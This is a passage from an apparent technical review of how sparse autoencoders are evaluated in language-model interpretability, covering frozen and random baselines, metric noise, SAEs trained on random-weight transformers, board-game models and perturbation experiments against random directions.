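| Probing, one latent | Frozen decoder | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents | Frozen decoder | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Probing, five latents | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| Causal editing | Frozen decoder | 0.166 | 0.004 |
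| Causal editing | Soft-frozen decoder | −0.008 | 0.004 |

By these thresholds, the headline probing gap is too small to detect by comparing two single runs, while the five-latent gaps are well above the noise. The auto-interpretability gap also exceeds its threshold, but that threshold uses a standard deviation Chanin measured on samples of 1,000 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200. In a separate experiment with 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 0.04, which is larger than the headline auto-interpretability gap.

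The thresholds are only a rough guide, because Chanin measured them on a different SAE and found that the noise can be almost twice as large for one SAE as for another. They also cover only the noise in the test. For causal editing, Chanin's standard deviation was 0.001, while Korznikov and colleagues' standard deviations on layer 12 were mostly between 0.03 and 0.05, presumably because they include differences between training runs. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is therefore above the table's threshold but well within the variation between runs.

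Chanin tracked four very different SAEs through training and compared the spread between their scores with how much each SAE's score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of spread to fluctuation was 14.2 for explained variance, 4.2 for single-latent probing, 2.6 for the RAVEL score and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. Explained variance, which separated the SAEs best, is also the test on which trained SAEs beat the frozen variants in all 30 comparisons. The frozen variants came closest to the trained SAEs on tests that were worse at distinguishing SAEs in general.

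Similar SAEs were even harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design with nested dictionaries of increasing size, using three seeds for each. On single-latent probing, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

Scores on two other SAEBench metrics sometimes fell during training. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. At the standard setting of ten latents, this score fell for two of the four SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one class more than those for related classes. This score fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were deleted. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal than an ideal SAE that used the true features.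 Chanin advises against using either metric, but Korznikov and colleagues did not rely on them, so this part of the audit does not affect the frozen-SAE results.

Sparse probing did better on the third question. Its scores generally rose as an SAE's decoder vectors matched the true features more closely, but they levelled off early. For nearly every trained SAE, probes using 16 latents detected whether a single feature was present with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between the SAE's decoder vectors and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore have the same probing score even if one has recovered the features much better than the other.

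The audit also qualifies the claim that standard metrics cannot distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Chanin's SAE with entirely random weights scored below the trained SAE on all six benchmarks. On the benchmark Chanin found most reliable, a larger probing suite with 113 tasks, the random SAE scored 0.745 and the trained SAE 0.881, and scores varied by at most 0.003 between repeats. However, Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's probing scores might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

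### What the baselines establish

Korznikov and colleagues were responding to researchers who had treated reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing as evidence that SAEs find a model's own features. If an SAE that cannot match those features one by one still scores 0.73 on causal editing, then a score of 0.72 for an ordinary SAE is not enough to show that it has found them. This reasoning holds even if the baseline is not fully random, as long as the baseline could not have recovered the features individually. The spherical-cap argument proves this for the soft-frozen decoder.

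With one latent, the best baseline also trailed the trained BatchTopK SAE on probing by only 0.014 to 0.048, depending on the model and layer. The gap should have been much larger if ordinary SAEs had cleanly isolated the tested concepts and frozen ones had not. On this test, training the whole SAE adds only a little to what a large dictionary with random parts achieves.

When the tests used five latents instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline was wider in five of the six pairings of SAE type and layer. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that learned latents complement one another better. It gives some support to the argument that SAEs learn features collectively, with several latents representing one feature, so that single-latent tests miss much of what training adds. But the lead was still only 0.03 to 0.07, too small for probing accuracy to count as proof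 that an SAE has found the model's features.

### From doubts about SAEs to doubts about metrics

In the February version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded from these results that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They also claimed in the abstract that SAEs fail at their core task, citing an experiment on artificial data. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features are much more common than others, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% and 7% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

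However, the appendix of the same version reported that the simpler TopK design recovered 43% of the features in this setting. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none. The failure therefore did not affect every SAE design. In their abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues accordingly report low recovery for three of four SAE designs and conclude that strong reconstruction is "insufficient to guarantee meaningful feature recovery".

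The November 2026 version adds the significance tests and results on SynthSAEBench, a more structured synthetic dataset. With the number of active latents set to 100, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs explained similar shares of the variance on this dataset (0.947 and 0.891), but the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.825 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK. The revised paper stresses in its conclusion that the findings are not a verdict against SAEs.

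The February version already suggested that evaluation practices might be insufficient. In a comment posted with it on the website Hugging Face, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs were "barely better than random baselines", but said the core takeaway was that current metrics are too weak. The revision moved the conclusion about metrics ahead of the one about SAEs. This order fits the evidence better, because a frozen SAE with a good score shows directly that the score does not require fully learned features, but is only indirect evidence of what an ordinary SAE has learned.

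The November version also proposes a procedure for anyone who wants to use standard metrics as evidence that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Use covariance-matched vectors for the frozen decoder and isotropic ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate the baselines on every metric that supports the claim.
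3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately.

Specifying the random vectors in advance removes one opportunity to pick the best result afterwards. Two additions from Chanin's audit would make the procedure more informative. An SAE with entirely random weights would show how high a score can be without training, and an SAE with shuffled decoder vectors would show which metrics depend on the decoder at all. A soft-frozen baseline with a stricter limit would help show how much of that baseline's performance comes from the learned component.

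Published responses have mostly accepted the result and looked for better tests. Chanin cites it as a finding that random-feature baselines match trained SAEs and presents the audit as complementary, but does not distinguish between the frozen designs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes checking whether an SAE finds the same features again when trained from a different seed. In its experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model could reach high auto-interpretability scores even though their features did not recur across seeds.

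## Why do SAEs find interpretable features in transformers with random weights?

SAEs probably find interpretable latents in random-weight transformers because much of the structure of text survives random processing. A token enters the model as the same vector every time, and an SAE can learn to detect the trace of that vector even after many random layers. In these experiments, the language model is random and the SAE is fully trained, which is the reverse of the frozen-SAE design.

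### Trained and random versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for each residual stream dimension. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public dataset for training language models. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

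| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing score | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above the control | Grows with depth |
| Before the first training step | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Learned | Random | Similar to trained | Low |
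| Control | Fresh noise at every position | Learned | Near chance | High throughout |

At every model size, the scores of the trained and random versions were much closer to each other than to those of the control. Scores rose with model size in all versions except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. This is plausible, since an SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, while one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, enough for five per token.

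Scores fell with depth in the models with up to 410 million parameters, but not in the one with a billion. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers, where one would expect the most abstract features. The comparison between trained and random models came out much the same with detection instead of fuzzing, with some of the SAEs trained on a billion tokens, and with the number of latents per dimension varied from 16 to 128.

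Reconstruction quality did not separate trained from random models either. The SAEs explained broadly similar shares of the variance in all versions except the control, where they often explained far less. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the checkpoint from before training did. The authors suggest this is because re-randomising kept the scale of the trained weights, which can be very different before training.

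### Why the loss-recovered score fails

The loss-recovered score measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstructed activations, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. If a trained model has losses of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0 respectively, the SAE scores 0.95.

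A random model predicts badly whichever activations it receives, so there is no lost performance for the SAE's reconstruction to recover. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Suppose a random model's loss is 10.9 with its own activations, 10.8 with zeros in their place and 10.95 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE would then score 1.5, higher than the 1 a perfect reconstruction gets, even though it made the predictions slightly worse. Heap and colleagues therefore treat this score as meaningful only for the trained model.

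### Latents that respond to one token

In the examples that Heap and colleagues show from Pythia-6.9B, the SAE latents from random models seem to respond to particular tokens. The top examples for one latent in the untrained checkpoint all contain "trainers", and those for another all contain "papers". In the re-randomised models, latents responded to "tasks", "small" and the fragment "Stark", which occurs in both "Tony Stark" and the city name "Starkville". These latents are easy to interpret, but they show only that the activations still carry the identity of the current token.

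To measure this tendency, the authors calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Let $A(v)$ be the latent's total activation on token $v$ in its top examples. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v), \qquad p(v) = \frac{A(v)}{\sum_{v'} A(v')}$$

A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0. One with 90% of its activation on "tasks" and 10% on "task" has an entropy of 0.33, and one that responds equally to ten different tokens has an entropy of 2.3.

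In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers were less specific to particular tokens. In the random models, it tended to be lower than in both the trained model and the control, and it did not rise with depth as it did in the trained models. So an SAE on a late layer of a random model finds much the same kind of latent as one on an early layer.

High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature. The control's latents had high entropy everywhere, responding to a wide range of tokens because no token had a stable vector to detect. Entropy is more informative when considered together with the fuzzing score. In Pythia-6.9B, the random models' latents generally had lower fuzzing scores the more tokens they responded to. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents responded to many different tokens and still matched their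 descriptions. A latent for economic growth would have to behave this way, because many words can express the idea.

Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of simplicity. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Their token entropy would be close to 0, like that of a latent that responds to every "the", even though detecting the context requires information from other tokens. The measure also covers only the top examples, so it misses any other tokens to which a latent responds weakly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which calculates entropy for SAEs on GPT-2, avoids this by counting every position where a latent is active.

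### Structure that survives random weights

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. One is that the model's input is already a sum of sparse features, and random weights leave this structure intact. For a single matrix multiplication, the argument takes one line. Suppose an activation $x$ is the sum of a few feature directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero, plus a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

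$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The new activation $Wx$ has the same sparse strengths $z$, but its directions are $WD$ instead of $D$. A large random matrix also roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so directions that were easy to tell apart usually remain so. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can therefore find latents that fire on the same tokens as those of an SAE trained on $x$.

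The simplest version of this argument treats every token as a feature. Then $z$ has a single 1, in the entry for the current token, and the columns of $D$ are the token embeddings. Every occurrence of "tasks" has the same input vector and therefore the same output vector. This remains true if an MLP layer replaces the matrix, because an MLP processes each position separately and always gives the same output for the same input. Attention makes the vectors vary by bringing in information from other positions, but the residual stream carries the original embedding forward, and each layer only adds to it.

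This would explain why the embeddings themselves can be random, as long as each token always gets the same vector. Only the control lacks this consistency, and its latents score near chance even though it keeps all the other trained weights. Consistent embeddings therefore seem to matter far more for the fuzzing score than learned weights do.

Random weights preserve far less structure in individual dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the individual dimensions of three language models, without SAEs, and repeated the search on copies with random weights. In the table, 0.5 is chance level.

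| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Features above 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The paper attributes the remaining signal in the random models to similarities between token embeddings that pass through the random weights. It suggests that the signal is stronger in Mistral because Mistral has a smaller vocabulary, of 32,000 tokens. A search without predefined features found only one candidate in the three random models, a group of five dimensions that responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". An SAE has an advantage over this method on a random model because it can learn whichever direction the random weights give each token.

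### Sparsity added by random networks

Heap and colleagues' other explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. They first illustrated this in two dimensions by combining three sparse features into two coordinates, so that the data points formed arms along the three feature directions. After they passed the points through a small random MLP, fewer points lay between the arms.

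They then ran a larger experiment on artificial data with 512 known features, about five active at a time, in 256 dimensions. SAEs recovered these features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. They also trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the data, and on the outputs of a random two-layer MLP applied to each dataset. For each SAE, they compared sparsity with explained variance.

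Before the MLP, the data with known features could be reconstructed much more sparsely than the noise, but after the MLP the difference was small. The random MLP's outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when the input was pure noise.

To test whether real language data behaves the same way, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of Pythia models and on GloVe vectors, which are older word representations learned from how often words occur together. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but the difference was smaller than it was for the artificial data. Both the GloVe vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random MLP.

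These experiments show that both effects are possible, but the authors leave open which one dominates in a random transformer. The small MLPs in the experiments lack a transformer's attention and residual stream. There are also no known features after the MLP to compare with the SAE's latents, so the authors use sparse reconstruction as a proxy for superposition. This proxy is weak because noise passed through a random MLP can also be reconstructed sparsely, even though it has no meaningful features.

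Added sparsity could help explain the good reconstruction scores, but it explains the interpretability scores less convincingly. The control sends noise through all the layers of a transformer, and its latents remain uninterpretable. The comparison isn't perfect, since those layers have trained weights. Feeding fresh noise into a random-weight transformer would test more directly whether added sparsity alone can produce interpretable latents.

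### An earlier result in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023, on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the distribution of the weights. An SAE trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The researchers could not make sense of other latents, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code.

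| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated score, all latents | Higher median for the shuffled model |
| Automated score, without single-token latents | Higher for the trained model |
| Human rating | Higher for the trained model |
| Predicting which next tokens a latent promotes | Median of 0.74 for the trained model, 0.50 for the shuffled one |

The automated score rated the shuffled model's latents as more interpretable than the trained model's. The shuffled model's latents fell into two distinct groups. Those that responded to a single token were more common than in the trained model and more strictly limited to their token, even when only weakly active, so the judge could easily predict their activations. The other latents scored about as low as ordinary neurons.

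The human ratings measure more than when latents fire, because the scoring guide also awarded points if a latent had a sensible effect on the model's output. The shuffled model's latents got no points for this. The last row of the table has a similar limitation. Random weights give a latent no meaningful connection to the next token, so the score could hardly have been above chance. The most relevant comparison for Heap and colleagues' result is therefore the automated score without single-token latents, which favours the trained model.

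### Chess and Othello

Language models for board games offer a stricter test, because researchers can compare latents with facts that no single token reveals. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The models' input was only lists of moves, so a model has to combine information from earlier moves to represent that a knight is now on f3.

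The authors trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 6 of each model and of a copy with random weights. They scored the SAEs in two ways, both based on F1, a measure that is high only if a detector misses few cases and raises few false alarms:

- Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of these latents.
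- Board reconstruction uses only latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact. It rebuilds whole positions in new games from these latents and compares them with the real positions.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
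| Supervised linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between trained and random models is large, especially in board reconstruction. Coverage may be higher for the random Othello model than for the random chess model partly because the facts are true more often in Othello. A latent that fired on every position would have an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that is true in a share $p$ of positions. An Othello board has up to 64 discs and 128 possible facts about which disc is on which square, while a chess board has at most 32 pieces and 768 possible facts, so the average $p$ is much higher in Othello.

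Even this test would be easy to pass if it counted information on the surface of the text. Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* explains that the chess scores leave out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a token's position in the move list already reveals much of the board. Including these pieces raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer of the trained chess model from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer has very little information about the board.

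The two studies tested for different things, so they do not contradict each other. A latent that fires on the move "Nf3" has a clear description and would do well at fuzzing. It is much less useful for reconstructing the board twenty moves later, because the knight may have moved or been captured by then. The board-game scores measure whether latents match something the model had to compute, and random models do not compute such things. To use these scores, however, researchers must know in advance which facts to look for, which is possible in chess but much harder in ordinary language.

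### How much of the similarity comes from the scoring?

Critics of the result from Heap and colleagues replied that the scoring accounts for part of the similarity. Auto-interpretability rewards a latent for being predictable and gives no credit for detecting something complex, so it favours the single-token latents that are common in random models. A made-up example shows how an average can hide the difference. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 in both models, while the others score 0.75 in the trained model and 0.55 in the random one:

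| Model | Share of single-token latents | Their score | Score of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random | 70% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The averages are identical although the trained model's other latents are much easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern when they separated the two groups.

Heap and colleagues' checks also suggest that the score is insensitive. They trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only two latents per dimension and four active latents per token. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard SAEs but had about the same auto-interpretability scores.

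The scores are also uncertain because they depend on how well Llama describes each latent. One latent in a re-randomised model responded to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlative" and "Dovlatov", but Llama missed this pattern and described it as responding to nouns and adjectives in various contexts. A better explainer could therefore raise the scores of random models further instead of separating them from trained ones.

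*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured how the scoring procedure affects interpretability scores for SAEs on two trained models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varied the text collection, the sample of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE's size. These scoring choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. Similar average scores for a trained and a random model are therefore weak evidence that their latents are alike.

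Retraining the SAE does distinguish trained models from random ones, and it requires no written descriptions of the latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts a latent as stable if at least 95% of SAEs trained from other random initializations contain a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to its own is at least 0.7. In layer 7 of the trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable and about 10% almost never reappeared. The stable share was far lower in a GPT-2 with random weights.

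One possible reason for this instability is that these SAEs have only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and 64 of them are active at once. Many latents must then respond to several tokens each, and a random model may have no natural way to group the tokens, so each SAE could learn different groups. A latent for a single token, by contrast, should reappear whenever the token has a consistent vector.

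### Features of the data or of the model?

The random-model results support the broader objection that SAEs may describe the text more than the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues note that activations reflect both the dataset and what the model does to it, and that an SAE mixes the two. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, regardless of how later layers use them. If the word "tasks" leaves a consistent trace in the residual stream, a latent for that trace helps reconstruction whether or not the rest of the model uses it.

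In a random transformer, no layer has learned to use what earlier layers produce, so every interpretable latent must come from the text, the tokenisation or the architecture. Some latents in a trained model probably come from the same sources, particularly those for single tokens. Interpretability alone is not enough to identify them, because a latent for "tasks" has equally clear top examples in trained and random models.

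In January 2025, Heap and colleagues concluded that SAEs may provide limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned. They are more cautious in the ICLR 2026 version, where they say that trained and random models have similar scores "in many settings" and change the title to one about the metrics. They add that the result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful computations. They recommend routinely using random-weight models as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

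The more cautious conclusion fits the other evidence better, because SAEs do pick up some of what a model has learned to compute. SAEs reconstruct the board better on trained chess models than on random ones, even though both models receive the same moves. On a trained language model, latents are less specific to single tokens in late layers than in early ones. If SAEs described only the text, we would expect neither difference.

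Even a latent that tracks a knight's position shows only that the activations contain that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the latent and see whether the model predicts different moves.

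## Do SAE features change a model's output more than random directions do?

SAE features change a model's output more than uniformly random directions do, but much of the difference disappears when the random directions resemble real activations. Interpretability scores do not measure this effect, because a latent may fire reliably on a concept that the model never uses.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also warns that the texts that activate a latent most strongly are a limited guide to its effect on the output. It proposes measuring that effect by amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt and checking how likely the model is to produce words for the latent's concept. RAVEL also intervenes on the model, but it covers only a few known facts. Perturbation experiments need no labelled concepts, so they can compare any two directions.

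### Pushing an activation along a direction

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text, and record the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer and the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token.
2. Choose a direction $d$ of length 1.
3. Replace $x$ with $x + \alpha d$ for a small length $\alpha$, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the new probabilities are from the original ones.
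5. Repeat with larger values of $\alpha$ and on many texts.

The usual measure in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ the probability after the push. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the push changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.09. If it swaps the most and least likely tokens, the divergence is 1.17. Some experiments instead measure how far the push moves the activations in a late layer. Others rotate $x$ towards $d$ without changing its length, and give the size of the push as an angle.

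In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated real residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small (12 layers, 768 dimensions) towards random ones. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change at once. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes to the activation have little effect on the output.

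One possible explanation is error correction. A model that computes with features in superposition would have to suppress the interference between them. A random push changes many features slightly, so the model might suppress it in the same way, while a push along one feature would soon become too large to suppress.

A push along a feature could change a model's output at a much shorter length than a push in a random direction. Suppose, for example, that GPT-2 small had 24,576 features with isotropic directions, and that changes of less than 5 units in a feature had no effect. A push along one feature would have an effect at a length of 5. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with its best-aligned feature, so a random push would need a length of about 34. If SAE latents are the model's features, they should show a similar advantage over random directions.

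*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial sums of SAE latents lacked the plateaus of real activations, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of latents. If a real activation were just a sum of SAE latents, the artificial sums should have had plateaus too. GPT-2 therefore responds to something in real activations that these sums do not reproduce.

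### Early comparisons with random vectors

In April 2024, Jack Lindsey reported one of the first direct comparisons in an update on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On tokens where a latent was active, Lindsey either set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The controls included random perturbations of the same size.

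Lindsey concluded that SAE features affect a model's output significantly more than one would expect by chance, but called the results preliminary. Removing a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it. Both changes move the activation the same distance along the feature's direction, but with opposite signs, so the effect depends on more than which direction is chosen. Removing a feature deletes information the model had at that token, whereas doubling it exaggerates that information.

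The same issue of the Transformer Circuits Thread summarises a test by Wes Gurnee, who replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. If the reconstruction error were just noise, both replacements should change the model's output by similar amounts. Over two million tokens, the KL divergence from the original output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the SAE reconstructions, depending on the layer.

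SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original vectors, but this did not explain the gap, because shortening the original vectors to the same length had almost no effect on the predictions. The gap also remained above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come only from errors accumulating over a text. Its size varied a great deal between tokens. Some reconstructions damaged the predictions about as much as a typical one of 500 random points for the same token, while others did far more damage.

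The same flaw in the control could explain both results, even though Lindsey's suggests that SAEs find directions the model uses and Gurnee's suggests that they miss something important. If uniformly random vectors have unusually weak effects, almost any vector derived from real activations will look important by comparison, whether it is an SAE feature or an SAE error.

### Why a uniformly random vector is a weak control

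The later layers probably respond most to the directions along which activations vary most, and a uniformly random perturbation lies mostly along other directions. Lindsey and Gurnee both raised this possibility.

By a rough calculation, Gurnee's whole result could arise because later layers are more sensitive to some dimensions than others and SAE errors lie mostly in the sensitive ones. For small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push's length. Suppose the later layers respond equally to $k$ of the 768 dimensions and ignore the rest. On average, a random push has $k/768$ of its squared length in those $k$ dimensions, so an SAE error of the same length that lies entirely within them would have $768/k$ times the effect. A ratio of 2.2 requires $k \approx 350$, and a ratio of 4.5 requires $k \approx 170$. Real models have no such sharp division, but even moderately uneven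 sensitivity could produce ratios of this size without anything unusual in the SAE's errors.

The bias could also go the other way. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether SAE features can stop a model from revealing personal information, notes that a uniformly random push moves activations away from the region where real ones lie. This might disrupt predictions for reasons unrelated to the feature under study. In GPT-2 small, though, uniformly random pushes had much weaker effects than more realistic ones.

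Heimersheim and Mendel used random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. They found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a problem with this comparison. The direction from $x$ to another activation $y$ is $y - x$, so the push removes $x$ as well as adding $y$. If $x$ and $y$ were perpendicular and equally long, half the squared length of the push would go into removing $x$. A push along an SAE decoder vector usually doesn't remove $x$.

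They replaced these directions with differences between two activations unrelated to $x$. If activations are sums of features plus a constant vector, the constant cancels in the difference:

$$y_1 - y_2 \approx \sum_j \left[a_j(y_1) - a_j(y_2)\right] f_j$$

Here $a_j(y)$ is the strength of feature $f_j$ in activation $y$. With this change, differences between real activations had only slightly more effect than differences between artificial activations with the same covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel's report now includes a note that the flawed baseline may largely explain their earlier result on sensitive directions.

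Which control is best depends on what the experiment is meant to show:

| Control | What an advantage over it would show |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random vector | The direction matters, not just the size of the push |
| Difference between two artificial activations with realistic covariance | Unequal variance does not explain the effect |
| Difference between two real activations | Other general properties of activations do not explain it either |
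| Decoder vectors of other SAE latents | The chosen latent differs from SAE latents in general |
| Mixture of SAE latents | Single latents matter more than the space they span |

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* compares each selected latent with 20 others drawn from the same SAE, pushing along their decoder vectors at the same tokens with the same strength. This is a good test of whether a particular latent has a special role, but it cannot show that SAE features as a group have more effect than random directions, because all the vectors compared come from the SAE.

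### SAE features against realistic controls

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with the better controls. Uniformly random replacements again did much less damage than SAE reconstructions, but realistic random replacements generally did about as much. In layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with various L0 values had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched control. In other layers, the reconstructions sometimes did more damage than this control and sometimes less. So SAE errors are not consistently worse than realistic random errors of the same size, but the differences between layers remain unexplained.

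They then pushed activations in layer 6 along the SAE decoder vectors of latents that were inactive in the text. The pushes ranged in length from 0 to 101, and the average distance between two real activations in that layer is about 82. Features from every SAE changed the output more than uniformly random vectors did. Features from some SAEs had more effect than the covariance-matched control, and features from others had less. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect, but according to Daniel Lee's write-up, this may be only because they point closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

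At a similar L0 of about 30, features from basic end-to-end SAEs had the least effect on the output of the three SAE types tested. This is surprising because these SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, so their features should matter more for the output. Features from a variant that is also trained to preserve later activations had more effect, but no more than those from ordinary SAEs. Lee suspects that end-to-end decoder vectors are spread more evenly through activation space, which would make them behave more like uniformly random vectors.

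If this is right, the size of the effect partly measures how much a direction points towards high-variance parts of the space, and is a poor guide to whether the model uses that direction as a feature. Lee and Heimersheim also relied mainly on averages, which can hide a minority of latents with strong effects. On single tokens, the advantage of realistic directions over uniformly random ones was less clear.

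A large effect may also be damage, since KL divergence rises both when the text becomes incoherent and when its topic changes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strong suppression of SAE features damaged unrelated control tasks at rates of 20.8% and 12.5% in two conditions, and made the text much more repetitive. Pushes of matched size in random directions did not damage the tasks. The SAE features had the larger effect here, but not because the model used the concepts in their labels.

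### Contrastive directions

These comparisons did not include a direction that could be expected to change the output, so a weak result for SAE features might only mean that the test was insensitive. More recent preliminary experiments added contrastive directions for this purpose. The researchers wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. They did the same for Python and Haskell code and for male and female subjects.

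The researchers rotated the last token's activation towards each direction and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. They did this in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and in layer 7 of Qwen 3 1.7B, using differences between real activations as random controls. Small rotations towards contrastive directions had strong effects. Rotations towards SAE features had to be much larger to have strong effects, and in most cases the features behaved like the random controls. Results were similar whether the researchers chose latents active on the prompt, latents active on the opposite kind of prompt, or random latents.

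The contrastive directions also had a meaningful effect. With a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin, around 80% of the tokens Qwen produced were Mandarin. The researchers took the weak response to SAE features as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model computes with.

This conclusion may be too strong, because a contrastive direction is not comparable to a single SAE latent. Switching from English to Mandarin changes the vocabulary, the grammar and the likely next tokens, so the direction may combine many features that the model uses together. The push also removes some of what made the prompt English, much as the flawed controls in GPT-2 removed part of the original activation, whereas pushes along SAE decoder vectors only added to the activation. A fairer comparison would use the combination of SAE latents that best separates the two languages.

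### How much computation produces a feature?

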